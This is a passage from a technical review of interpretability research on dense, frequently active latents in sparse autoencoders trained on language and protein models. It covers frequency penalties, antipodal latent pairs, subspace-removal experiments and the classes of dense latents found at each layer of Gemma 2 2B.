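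One member of the team replied that something like this was "pretty plausible", and that the team had published the penalty as an idea for others to build on. Another defended trying the penalty without a theoretical justification, arguing that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning if the evaluation measures the right thing. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that when training starts from a different random seed, the individual frequent latents change but the space they span stays much the same, which fits the idea of a dense subspace.

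The frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2 is a modified version of this one. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent latents to a term that keeps the L0 near a chosen target. An aggressive setting eliminated every latent with a frequency above 10%, as measured on 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. In the SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, the more frequent of the remaining latents were only slightly less interpretable than the rarer ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the SAEs also use a Matryoshka loss, which Smith and colleagues had not yet tested with their penalty. Neither document reports testing whether the penalty removed dense latents or split them.

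### Binary latents

Dense latents can also appear when researchers try to make latents easier to interpret. Many latents have a clear meaning when strongly active but respond to unrelated text when weakly active. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a latent that is active inside the documentation of Python code over the top 70% of its range, and in many other kinds of text below that. They tried to prevent this by allowing each latent only the values 0 and 1, so that none could be weakly active.

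They applied this to SAEs and to transcoders, which are built like SAEs but predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. Most of their tests used transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. The binary versions scored at least as well as the ordinary ones at every layer and value of k when the scores were unweighted, but often scored worse when the scores were weighted by frequency.

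The reason appears to be a group of very frequent latents. At layer 9, the most frequent binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues examined one of these frequent latents and could not interpret it. They suspect that the information weak activations once carried moved into the frequent latents, and that some of a model's activations may never divide into interpretable parts.

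The reversal may not hold across models. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary transcoders scored higher both with and without frequency weighting. In a test where a language model judges whether a highlighted token activates the latent, they scored 0.88 against 0.78 without weighting and 0.80 against 0.66 with it. These scores come from a single training run, while those for the smaller model are averages over three.

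Weighted scores are also less reliable when the sample of latents is small. Quirke and colleagues scored 100 latents per layer. If 99 of them were active on 0.1% of tokens and one on 50%, that one latent would have 83% of the weight, and the result would depend mostly on whether the sample included it. Sampling latents in proportion to their frequency would avoid this.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether low-scoring latents are noise. They sorted the latents of one binary transcoder by interpretability score and divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations. They then set each group to zero in turn and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. Almost all the groups had nearly the same effect, apart from two with very high scores, so a latent's score mostly did not indicate how much its activations matter to the model.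 If the dense latents were meaningless leftovers of training, removing them should have done less damage.

### Frequent latents in a protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found a similar drop in interpretability outside language, in a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Boltz-1 processes residues, the amino acids in a protein's chain, much as a language model processes tokens. The SAEs have 2,048 latents with k = 256, so the average latent is active on 12.5% of residues, which is already dense by the usual definition.

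Jedryszek and Crook tested whether latents that recur when training is repeated are easier to interpret. Their first comparison found no difference, but it happened to use a band of frequent latents where "almost no latent is crisply interpretable". They then tested latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. Only 17 of 141 passed, so most of these less frequent latents were hard to interpret too. They give no pass rate for the frequent band, so we can't tell how much lower it was.

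In their test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is given five stretches of 33 residues, each with some residues highlighted. Four come from places where the latent is active, and one is an intruder. A latent passes if the model picks out the intruder at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test needs no description of the latent, but the model relied mainly on which amino acids were highlighted, which its instructions had told it to look at first. It was right in 34.3% of trials, and a simple rule that compared only the mix of amino acids was right in 36.3%. In 150 trials where the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder and the real examples, the model was right only 15.3% of the time.

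A test like this is biased against latents that depend on context. A latent for helices, a common shape in folded proteins, would be active on many different amino acids and would probably fail. Jedryszek and Crook also compared latents with known labels, without using a language model. Three of these labels, helix, sheet and coil, together cover every residue, so each covers a third on average. The best latents for these labels had a mean F1 score of 0.67, where F1 combines the fraction of a latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of the label's cases it finds. This is a modest result, since a latent active on every residue would score 0.5 for a label covering a third of them. But a latent would have to be active on at least a sixth of all residues to score 0.67 for such a label, which suggests that some dense latents in these SAEs do track the protein's local structure,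 if imperfectly.

Among latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency in each layer, selecting those that recur across training runs raised the share matching a known label by a factor of 1.72. The factor was about 1.45 between the 60th and 80th percentiles, and there was no gain in the top fifth. Recurrence, which is often taken as a sign that a latent is real, therefore doesn't help identify real latents among the most frequent ones.

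### How scoring methods treat frequent latents

Most automated scores depend on a contrast between passages where a latent is active and passages where it is not. For a frequent latent, the second kind may hardly exist. If activations fall at random, the share of passages without any is:

| Activation frequency | No activation in 33 tokens | No activation in 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 77% |
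| 1% | 72% | 8% |
| 10% | 3% | practically none |

The lengths are those of the protein stretches Jedryszek and Crook use and of the passages from which Quirke and colleagues generate descriptions. Real activations tend to cluster, so a latent for fiction could be active throughout a novel and inactive throughout a manual. A latent for a token's position in its sentence is active in every passage and takes much the same range of values in each, so even a model with the correct description could not rank passages by their highest activation, as Smith and colleagues' test requires.

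High scores are easier to get for rare latents. Suppose half the test passages are unrelated text on which the latent is inactive. A model that can separate related passages from unrelated ones, but can't tell strong activations from weak ones, still reaches a Spearman correlation of about 0.93. Quirke and colleagues found a latent that was described as words about searching and had perfect scores, although it was inactive on several such words in the same passages. The scores didn't reflect this because the inactive examples were random text, and inactive examples with a similar meaning would have lowered them.

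Intruder tests have a related problem, because the latent can also be active somewhere in the intruder passage. This happened in 5.8% of Jedryszek and Crook's trials, mostly with the densest latents. Excluding these trials barely changed the results, but the latents tested came from the less frequent band, where this should happen less often.

The tests therefore probably cause part of the fall in scores as frequency rises, though none of these studies measures how much. Predicting activity token by token, as Cunningham and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of dense latents because it doesn't need passages where they are inactive. But the model that writes the description would still have to infer the property from a few dozen examples. It can easily detect that they all mention searching, but is much less likely to detect that the highlighted words all come early in their sentences.

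## Whether dense latents come from the model or from training

Researchers could ignore dense latents if SAE training produced them from any activations. To test whether it does, Sun and colleagues removed the part of a model's activations that dense latents reconstruct and trained new SAEs on the remainder. Hardly any dense latents formed, so they depend on something in the activations. This does not show that each dense latent matches a feature of the model, and individual latents change when training starts from a different random seed.

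### Recurring dense latents in GPT-2 small

The main rival explanation came from OpenAI. Gao and colleagues looked by hand at the densest latents in a range of SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The SAEs differed in width and other settings, but all of them used text in windows of 64 tokens. Four latents kept turning up:

| Active on about | Strongest activations |
|---|---|
| 40% of tokens | late in the window |
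| 35% of tokens | early in the window, except on the first token |
| 30% of tokens | the first token of the window |
| 20% of tokens | repetitive text, such as series of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves |

Random noise would not repeatedly produce the same latents. But the first-token latent is active more often than first tokens occur. Only one token in 64 is the first in its window, so about 95% of this latent's activations must be on other tokens. Its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much smaller on later ones. Gao and colleagues could not interpret the small values and conjectured that they were interference. The repetition latent also has a clear meaning only when it is strongly active. A latent can therefore be dense because it combines a rarer feature with many weak activations.

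Among the ten densest latents, Gao and colleagues often found two with nearly opposite decoder directions. The first-token latent and the repetition latent always seemed to have such a partner, and the less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. They conjectured that these pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure", with one latent cancelling the other's errors. For example, if the first-token latent wrongly has a value of 2 on a token, an opposite latent with a value of 2 cancels it. The partner would then correct an error of the SAE and correspond to nothing in the model.

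They also found that a high L0 can create dense latents. When k is a large fraction of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations, an SAE can do well by learning the k directions of greatest variance and using them on every token. Solutions with many dense latents began to appear around k = 256 and were clearest at k = 512. A high L0 cannot be the whole explanation, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues found some dense latents in Gemma 2 9B with an L0 below 100.

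### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues ran their experiment on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer:

1. They trained a TopK SAE on activations from 1 billion tokens of web text and measured how often each latent was active on 100 million tokens from another collection.
2. They took the latents active on more than 10% of tokens and found the subspace that these latents span, meaning every direction that one can build by adding and subtracting theirs.
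3. They set the part of each activation inside this subspace to zero. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new activation is x′ = x − QQᵀx.
4. They trained a new SAE on the altered activations.
5. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents.

They did all this with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

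The old dense latents could not come back, because the activations no longer varied in those directions. But if training always makes some latents dense, others should have replaced them. At both widths, the new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original, while the comparison SAE still had them. Sun and colleagues report "virtually no dense latents". *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports no new frequent latents after the removal.

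By contrast, in Neel Nanda's experiment on the rarest latents of a one-layer model, a new cluster replaced the old one. The comparison is inexact because Nanda constrained the latents instead of altering the activations, but it suggests that dense latents depend more on the activations than the rare latents did.

Sun and colleagues' experiment matches the number of latents it compares but not how active they are. Dense latents are active on so many tokens that removing their subspace probably removes much more of the variation in the activations than removing the comparison subspace does. Removing the same amount of variation elsewhere would show whether losing that much variation is enough to suppress dense latents. The choice of layer also matters, because SAEs for the last two layers have more dense latents than those for the middle layers, and their dense subspace points in different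 directions. Sun and colleagues found the more conceptual dense latents in the middle layers, so the experiment does not directly test the ones that matter most for abstract features.

They also checked whether dense latents disappear with longer training. The number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 training steps in every SAE in the experiment, so dense latents are not a sign that training stopped too early. This is weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' conjecture, because training can also settle permanently on a poor solution.

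### Why one line needs two latents

Pairs of opposite latents have a simpler explanation than failed optimisation. Suppose a model stores a quantity t along a direction d, and t can be positive or negative. A latent's value in an ordinary SAE cannot fall below zero, so a latent with direction d can only reconstruct the positive half of the line. A second latent with direction −d can cover the rest:

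z₁ = max(t, 0), z₂ = max(−t, 0), and z₁d + z₂(−d) = td

The latents z₁ and z₂ are an antipodal pair. When t is 3, z₁ is 3 and z₂ is 0. When t is −3, z₁ is 0 and z₂ is 3.

Sun and colleagues measured how closely each latent i fits this pattern with an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. A latent with an exactly opposite partner scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found scores near 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

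The score rises strongly with activation frequency. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. A score of 0.9 requires cosines of about −0.95 for both the encoder and the decoder. The same trend appears in TopK SAEs for layer 11 of GPT-2 small and layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and in a JumpReLU SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B.

In principle, an SAE could also represent the whole line with one latent. The decoder's constant c could move the zero point to the lowest value of t, so that the latent never needs to be negative. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when a pair is better. Dorrell studied an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, which adds up the values of the latents, and data that vary along a single line. Here are two small examples with five tokens each:

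| Values on the line | Total activity with one latent | Total activity with a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3, with the zero point at 0 | 4, with the zero point at 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, with the zero point at 0 | 6, with the zero point at 2 |

The best zero point is the median. If a quantity is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the best solution is an antipodal pair of latents. Dorrell proved that no third latent is needed, even if some values form a cluster far from the rest. The threshold of one half holds when the penalty is small.

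This explains why dense latents have partners and rare ones don't. It also means pairs are the best solution to the training problem rather than a failure to solve it. In the theory, each latent in a pair is active on at most 50% of tokens. Dorrell notes that this fits the observed dense latents, although Sun and colleagues mention earlier studies that found latents active on more than 50% of tokens.

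The proof does not cover TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, which limit the number of active latents rather than their values. In the second example, both solutions activate one latent on four of the five tokens, so neither is sparser. But a pair still needs fewer activations if many values lie near the middle of the range, because neither latent has to be active there.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports evidence against Gao and colleagues' explanation: most of the frequent latents have an opposite partner, and the two are never active together. Such pairs can't cancel each other's mistakes, because that requires both latents to be active on the same token. This doesn't rule out cancellation in the SAEs that Gao and colleagues examined, where one partner looked uninterpretable. But an uninterpretable partner could also represent the lower half of a real quantity whose low values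 are hard to describe.

Some pairs of latents may represent two separate features. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, unrelated rare features shared a line by pointing in opposite directions. Paired latents could still be separate features even though they are never active together, because their encoders compute the same number with opposite signs, so only one can be active at a time even when both features are present. But sharing a line works badly for frequent features, which would often be present together.

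Other researchers have tried to avoid pairs by allowing latents to take negative values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, keep the k latents with the largest absolute values. In sentences that differed by one word, one of their latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, their SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs did. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes signed latents for the same reason.

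Splitting a property between two opposite latents can also make it appear less frequent than it is. If one latent is active on 40% of tokens and its opposite on 35%, and they are never active together, the property they represent is nonzero on 75% of tokens. A histogram would show two moderately dense latents instead of one very dense quantity. The two densest latents in GPT-2 small, which track late and early positions, could be such a pair, although Gao and colleagues do not list them as opposites.

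### Stable subspace, unstable latents

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that changing the seed changes the dense latents but leaves the subspace they span largely the same. A reader suggested in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* that dense latents are axes of a dense subspace, which would fit this result.

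Sparsity identifies the correct axes only if the quantities they represent are seldom present together. If only one of two perpendicular quantities is present on each token, latents aligned with them need one activation, while latents rotated by 45 degrees need two. If both are present on every token, almost any pair of axes needs two, so limiting the number of active latents does not favor the correct pair.

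SAE latents in general often change with the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Latents that almost always recurred had a mean activation frequency of 0.44%, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never did. These unstable latents still spanned similar subspaces from one seed to the next.

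That subspace is much larger than the one dense latents span. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, so even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal. Sun and colleagues' figures imply about 105 dense latents in a published SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. These span at most 5% of the dimensions, and less if they form pairs. Two subspaces that small are much less likely to match by chance. However, the workshop abstract gives no figure for the overlap, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

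Stability also seems to fall as more latents are active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on 1 billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. This fits the idea that a weaker sparsity constraint leaves more freedom in the choice of axes. But stability at k = 256 was near zero at every training length tested, so some other problem with those SAEs could also be responsible.

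### What a dense latent could represent

The removal experiment and the comparison across seeds rule out different things:

| A dense latent is | After removing the subspace | With a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| one feature of the model | no dense latents | same subspace, same latents |
| an arbitrary axis of a dense subspace | no dense latents | same subspace, different latents |
| a sum of many rare features | no dense latents | similar subspace, possibly different latents |
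| a product of training alone | new dense latents | no reason for the same subspace |

The experiments are therefore evidence that the activations contain dense structure, but the removal experiment cannot show what that structure consists of. The seed result is evidence against treating every dense latent as a feature, though some may be features. The position latents that Gao and colleagues kept finding in GPT-2 small are good candidates. But they recognised these latents by what activated them, and two latents can both track position and point in slightly different directions.

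The possibility that dense latents are sums of rare features matters most for determining how common abstract features are. Suppose 200 unrelated features are each present on 0.1% of tokens, and an SAE represents their shared part with one latent. If the features occur independently, at least one is present on 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of tokens. The latent would be dense even though each feature is rare, and removing its direction would remove the dense latent too. A wider SAE might separate the features, but doubling the width from 16,384 to 32,768 did not eliminate dense latents.

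Some dense latents may also compensate for the SAE's constant vector. Sun and colleagues and the workshop abstract both report that some dense latents closely align with it. If the right amount of this vector varies from token to token, an SAE could use a dense latent to adjust that amount. The variation would be real but need not correspond to a concept.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge most of this uncertainty. They "do not claim that all dense latents encode interpretable or meaningful signals", and suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. They also say that dense latents may span the model's dense representations without aligning with them, because latents that are often active together can be mixed without harming reconstruction. Some of their position latents track both sentences and paragraphs, which may be an example of this. Their classification explains less than half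 of the dense latents and rests mainly on JumpReLU SAEs for one model. They still see the results as a reason not to penalise frequent latents, and suggest reserving part of an SAE for dense subspaces instead.

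## What dense latents represent at each depth

The removal experiment links dense latents to something in a model's activations but doesn't identify it. To identify it, Sun and colleagues tested the dense latents in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, numbered 0 to 25. They found six classes, most of which relate to text structure, grammar or the choice of the next token. Only the "context-binding" latents seem to follow what a passage is about, and it is unclear what they encode. More than half of the dense latents fit none of the classes.

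The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had 16,384 latents each. Every class has its own automated test:

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | word type predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 |
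| Context-binding | the current topic, or something related to it | more than 75% of changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | parts of the activation with little direct effect on the output | more than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it |
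| Principal-component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

Sun and colleagues chose the cut-offs to illustrate the classes and did not expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed two tests, they assigned it to the class whose test they trusted more. They trusted the context-binding test less than the tests for sentence position, letters and the nullspace.

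### Position and word type in the early layers

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model. At each token, they measured how far the activation extends along a latent's decoder direction. They compared this with the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text.

They measured the activation instead of the latent's own value because the SAE sets low values to zero, even if the direction still carries information about position. Gao and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in GPT-2 small, where TopK probably kept the two position latents from activating at lower values. The latents' frequencies of 40% and 35% may therefore understate how often the model tracks position.

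A rank correlation of 0.4 is modest, since it accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. But the position latents clearly stand apart from the other dense latents, and examples confirm what they track. At layer 5, one latent is active at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. Another is active at the beginnings of paragraphs. It does not respond to extra line breaks that only change the formatting, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than the line-break token.

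Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. All of them depend on context, because the current token alone doesn't determine its position. But they carry no information about the paragraph's subject.

The meaningful-word latents are closer to token-level features. Sun and colleagues measured dense latents on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a grammatical label. They tested how well each label predicts whether a latent is active, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Narrow categories such as verbs did poorly, but a broad category of meaningful words (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) reached about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers. An AUC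 of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens where the latent is active are meaningful words, and 80% of the tokens where it is inactive are not.

The test's distinction between meaningful words and function words only approximates what the latents encode. In one pair at layer 2, one latent is active on words with a lot of meaning, and its partner is active on function words such as "the" and "in". But the partner is also active on proper nouns, which the test counts as meaningful words.

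### Latents that follow a passage

In the middle layers, some dense latents are active on long unbroken runs of tokens. A frequent latent will have some runs by chance, so Sun and colleagues divided the average length of a latent's runs by the length expected if it activated at random. For a latent with activation frequency p, the expected length is 1/(1 − p) tokens, or 1.25 tokens for a latent active on 20% of tokens. Position latents also have long runs, so the context-binding class excludes latents whose activity can be explained by position.

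These latents come in antipodal pairs. Within a pair, the active latent often changes when the text moves to another topic or entity:

| Pair | One latent is active on | Its partner is active on |
|---|---|---|
| 7541 and 2009, layer 12 | facts about a casino | the search for a buyer |
| the same pair in another text | healthcare | a press conference |
| 14906 and 14599, layer 12 | the description of a game | the teams, and winning or losing |
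| the same pair in another text | text or numbers about sunrise | years or locations |
| 15275 and 11449, layer 13 | children's mental health | mentions of a podcast |
| the same pair in another text | promotions at Dave & Buster's, an American restaurant and arcade chain | financial measures |

The two latents cover opposite halves of one line, so the switch between them is less remarkable than it looks. It is more surprising that the same line separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

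Descriptions written by a language model show the same variation. Sun and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash five passages at a time on which latent 7541 is active. When all five came from the same text, the descriptions were specific, mentioning the band Greta Van Fleet in one case, the *Beautiful Creatures* books in another, and totalitarian ideologies in a third. When the passages came from different texts, the descriptions were vague and mentioned things like lists of related items, or being in control, leading or advancing.

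Finding that a latent is active on a topic does not show that the model uses it to represent the topic. Sun and colleagues therefore changed the activations and observed what the model wrote:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text, ending at a line break.
2. From this text, they collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent of a pair was active.
3. They let the model continue the text normally. Gemini then judged whether the continuation was more like the phrases of one latent or the other, or whether this was unclear.
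4. They had the model continue the text again while steering it towards one latent. At the last token, they removed the pair's line from the activation and added the latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. They did the same for the other latent.

The measure of success is the share of "flips" that go in the intended direction, where a flip is a change in the judgement compared with the normal continuation. If steering had no effect, about half the flips should be correct, because random variation between continuations should produce as many one way as the other. The pair at layer 13 in the table had 81.5% correct flips, and the pair of latents 14906 and 14599 had 76.5%. Sun and colleagues plotted only pairs with at least 40 flips. If the flips are independent, 30 or more out of 40 would be correct by chance about once in 900 tries, so the effect is probably real for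 pairs that score this high.

They then had continuations judged against phrases from other texts. For the 11 pairs with the best scores, which come from layers 12 to 17, the results were very different:

| Source of the phrases | Share of "unclear" judgements |
|---|---|
| The same text | 2.4% to 5.1% |
| Other texts | 53.1% to 79.8% |

Steering a latent therefore reliably moves the model towards what the latent was active on earlier in the same text, but the result often has no clear relation to what the latent is active on in other texts. For an ordinary latent with a fixed meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, phrases from other texts should match the result nearly as well as phrases from the same text, because they would also be about the bridge.

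### A general property or a slot

One explanation is that each latent represents a general property that is hard to name. For example, latent 7541 might be active on the main subject of a text, and latent 2009 on events surrounding it. In an article about the sale of a casino, these would be the casino and the search for a buyer. In the other text, they would be healthcare and the press conference. Steering towards the subject would then produce casino facts in one text and healthcare in the other.

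This would also explain the unclear judgements. A continuation about a casino has little in common with phrases about sunrise or a restaurant chain, even if each is the main subject of its text. Gemini would have to identify the role the phrases play, although their topics are much more obvious. Running the same test on rarer latents with known general meanings would show how often Gemini misses such a property.

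The descriptions of latent 7541 hint at a shared property. Four of the ten descriptions based on passages from different texts refer to specific entities or concepts. But a language model might also write a description like "a specific named concept" when the passages have almost nothing in common.

The other explanation is that a pair's meaning changes with the text. Sun and colleagues compare it to a register, where a computer temporarily stores a value. A positive value on the line could mean "the topic introduced here" and a negative one "the other topic", while the surrounding text determines what those topics are. Steering would then select one of the topics already in the text without adding any information about casinos or healthcare.

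A slot would conflict with the idea that each direction has one fixed meaning. An activation could still be a sum of directions, but to tell what the model represents, someone would need to know both which directions are present and what the slot refers to in the current text. The usual way to interpret a latent is to collect its strongest activations from many documents and look for a common topic. This would fail even if the model used the slot the same way every time.

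It would also change how to interpret a high activation frequency. A slot could be active on a fifth of all tokens even if every topic it refers to is rare. The common feature would then be tracking the current topic, and the model would still need other, rarer features for casinos and healthcare.

Two papers give separate evidence that language models use something like slots. If a text mentions a cook from Lima and a pilot from Oslo, a model has to remember which person belongs to which city to answer questions about them. In *How do language models bind entities in context?*, Feng and Steinhardt found that models mark matching entities and attributes with "binding ID vectors". These vectors form a subspace and often work across different tasks, so they do not depend on particular people or cities. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling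 and Inui describe a low-dimensional subspace divided into "cells". Each cell corresponds to a numbered entity and a relation, and the model retrieves the attribute from the matching cell.

The two results make it more plausible that dense latents are slots, because they show that models can reuse the same directions for different content. But neither result shows that dense latents are slots, and Sun and colleagues say their own findings don't directly prove it either. Tracking which city belongs to which person is also a different task from tracking a topic over a long passage.

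In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested SAE latents in the same model at a similar depth. They used three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each, trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations after layer 12. They looked for "pointer-like" latents, which support the same operation on different content. In one task, the model is given a random sequence of words followed by a target word, and has to copy the target when the sequence appears again.

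For each of four tasks, Hoang and colleagues selected latents that were active in at least 90% of the examples the model got right, across many prompts and answers. They then removed the selected latents to check that the model needed them. In a task where the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, removing nine latents of a TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6% on average.

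They also measured how removing a single latent changes the scores of all possible next tokens. A latent that always promotes the same words should have a similar effect in every context. The four tasks and three SAEs produced 239 selections, counting a latent once for each task it was selected for. Only three selections had effects that pointed consistently in one direction, and another three had effects confined to a small subspace. The rest had no stable pattern. One would expect this if a latent performs a fixed function on inputs that vary with the prompt.

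However, the effects of latents with more ordinary meanings also changed with context. Hoang and colleagues tested latents that help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction, although effects confined to a small subspace were much more common than among the pointer-like latents. So a latent whose effects change with context isn't necessarily a slot. The study also doesn't show how often the pointer-like latents are active in ordinary text, and a latent can be active in nearly every copying task without being dense elsewhere.

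A more direct test would be to insert the same paragraph about healthcare into many texts. If a latent represents a property of the paragraph itself, the same member of the pair should be active each time. If the pair is a slot, the active member could depend on which other topics the text contains. The paragraph would also need to play the same role in every text to rule out a property such as "main subject", which depends on the rest of the text too.

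### Output signals in the last layers

Most dense latents at layer 25 are easier to explain by their effects than by the text they respond to. Layer 25 is the last layer before the unembedding, a matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on these scores, and together they form what Sun and colleagues call a quasi-nullspace.

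To find latents that represent this space, they took the ten directions with the least effect and measured the share of each latent's encoder direction's length that lies in their span. The share would be about 0.07 for a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. At layer 25, it was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Of those above 0.2, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

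These latents would be hard to interpret from the text. The tokens they promote don't help either, because they are usually ones the model rarely saw in training. But some of the latents affect the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is confident about one.

A direction that barely affects the scores directly can still change the entropy, because the model applies RMSNorm before the unembedding. RMSNorm divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its overall size. If the model adds a large component in the nullspace, the rest of the vector shrinks after rescaling, and the scores move closer together. For example, if only two tokens are possible and their scores are 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98%. If rescaling halves the scores to 2 and 0, that probability falls to 88%, but the order of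 the tokens stays the same.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 tokens of web text by removing the information along each latent's direction. Some nullspace latents changed the model's entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. Latent 14325 had the largest effect. Its combined activity with its partner, 13748, correlates strongly with entropy, and removing the pair lowers entropy. When the researchers kept the rescaling fixed, the effect was much smaller, which supports the explanation.

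Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some may be involved in attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little information. Their findings therefore explain what some nullspace latents do, but the "nullspace" label mainly describes where a latent's direction lies.

Another fifth of the dense latents at layer 25 are alphabet latents, which promote or suppress next tokens that share a first letter, unlike latents for the spelling of the current token. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents, 21 of them dense. For example, the latents for R and T are each active on 16% of tokens. Alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer.

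The SAE also has rarer latents for longer beginnings, such as one for "br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this mixture to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad property into narrower ones. Here, a latent's density depends partly on how many letters it covers, and the more general latent still represents only spelling.

Unlike the other classes, the principal-component latents have no known function. Sun and colleagues found that one antipodal pair of dense latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. The other dense latents, despite being active so often, have little in common with even the top five components. Changing the SAE's width or L0 didn't remove the pair or add many more like it. The latents in the pair usually can't be interpreted from the text.

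### How dense latents change with depth

The three groups of layers differ in what their dense latents represent, but not always in how many there are. Sun and colleagues counted the latents above four thresholds, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, in every layer:

| Layers | Number of dense latents | Main kinds identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | occasional spikes just above the 5% and 10% thresholds | position and word type |
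| 5–23 | stable at every threshold | sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, then context-binding |
| 24–25 | higher | nullspace and alphabet |

The early spikes consist largely of meaningful-word latents. The spikes do not appear at the 20% and 30% thresholds, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in SAE training rather than a real difference between layers.

They also compared the directions of dense latents across layers. For each pair of layers, they measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by latents active on more than 20% of tokens. An angle near 0° means the subspaces largely overlap, and one near 90° means they have little in common. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers differ from both.

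For comparison, they took 100 random non-dense latents from each layer and found angles near 90° between almost all the resulting subspaces. But this comparison exaggerates how unusual the dense subspace is. Two random samples from thousands of latents would mostly contain different features, so they would look unrelated even if every feature kept the same direction from layer to layer. Following the same rare features through the layers would be a fairer comparison.

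The shared subspace in the middle layers is still useful for understanding context-binding latents, since all 11 of the best pairs come from these layers. If the model keeps the current topic in a slot, later layers need to read it from the same place. Layers that use the same general property would also need to read it from the same place, so the stable subspace fits either explanation.

### How much of this concerns abstract concepts

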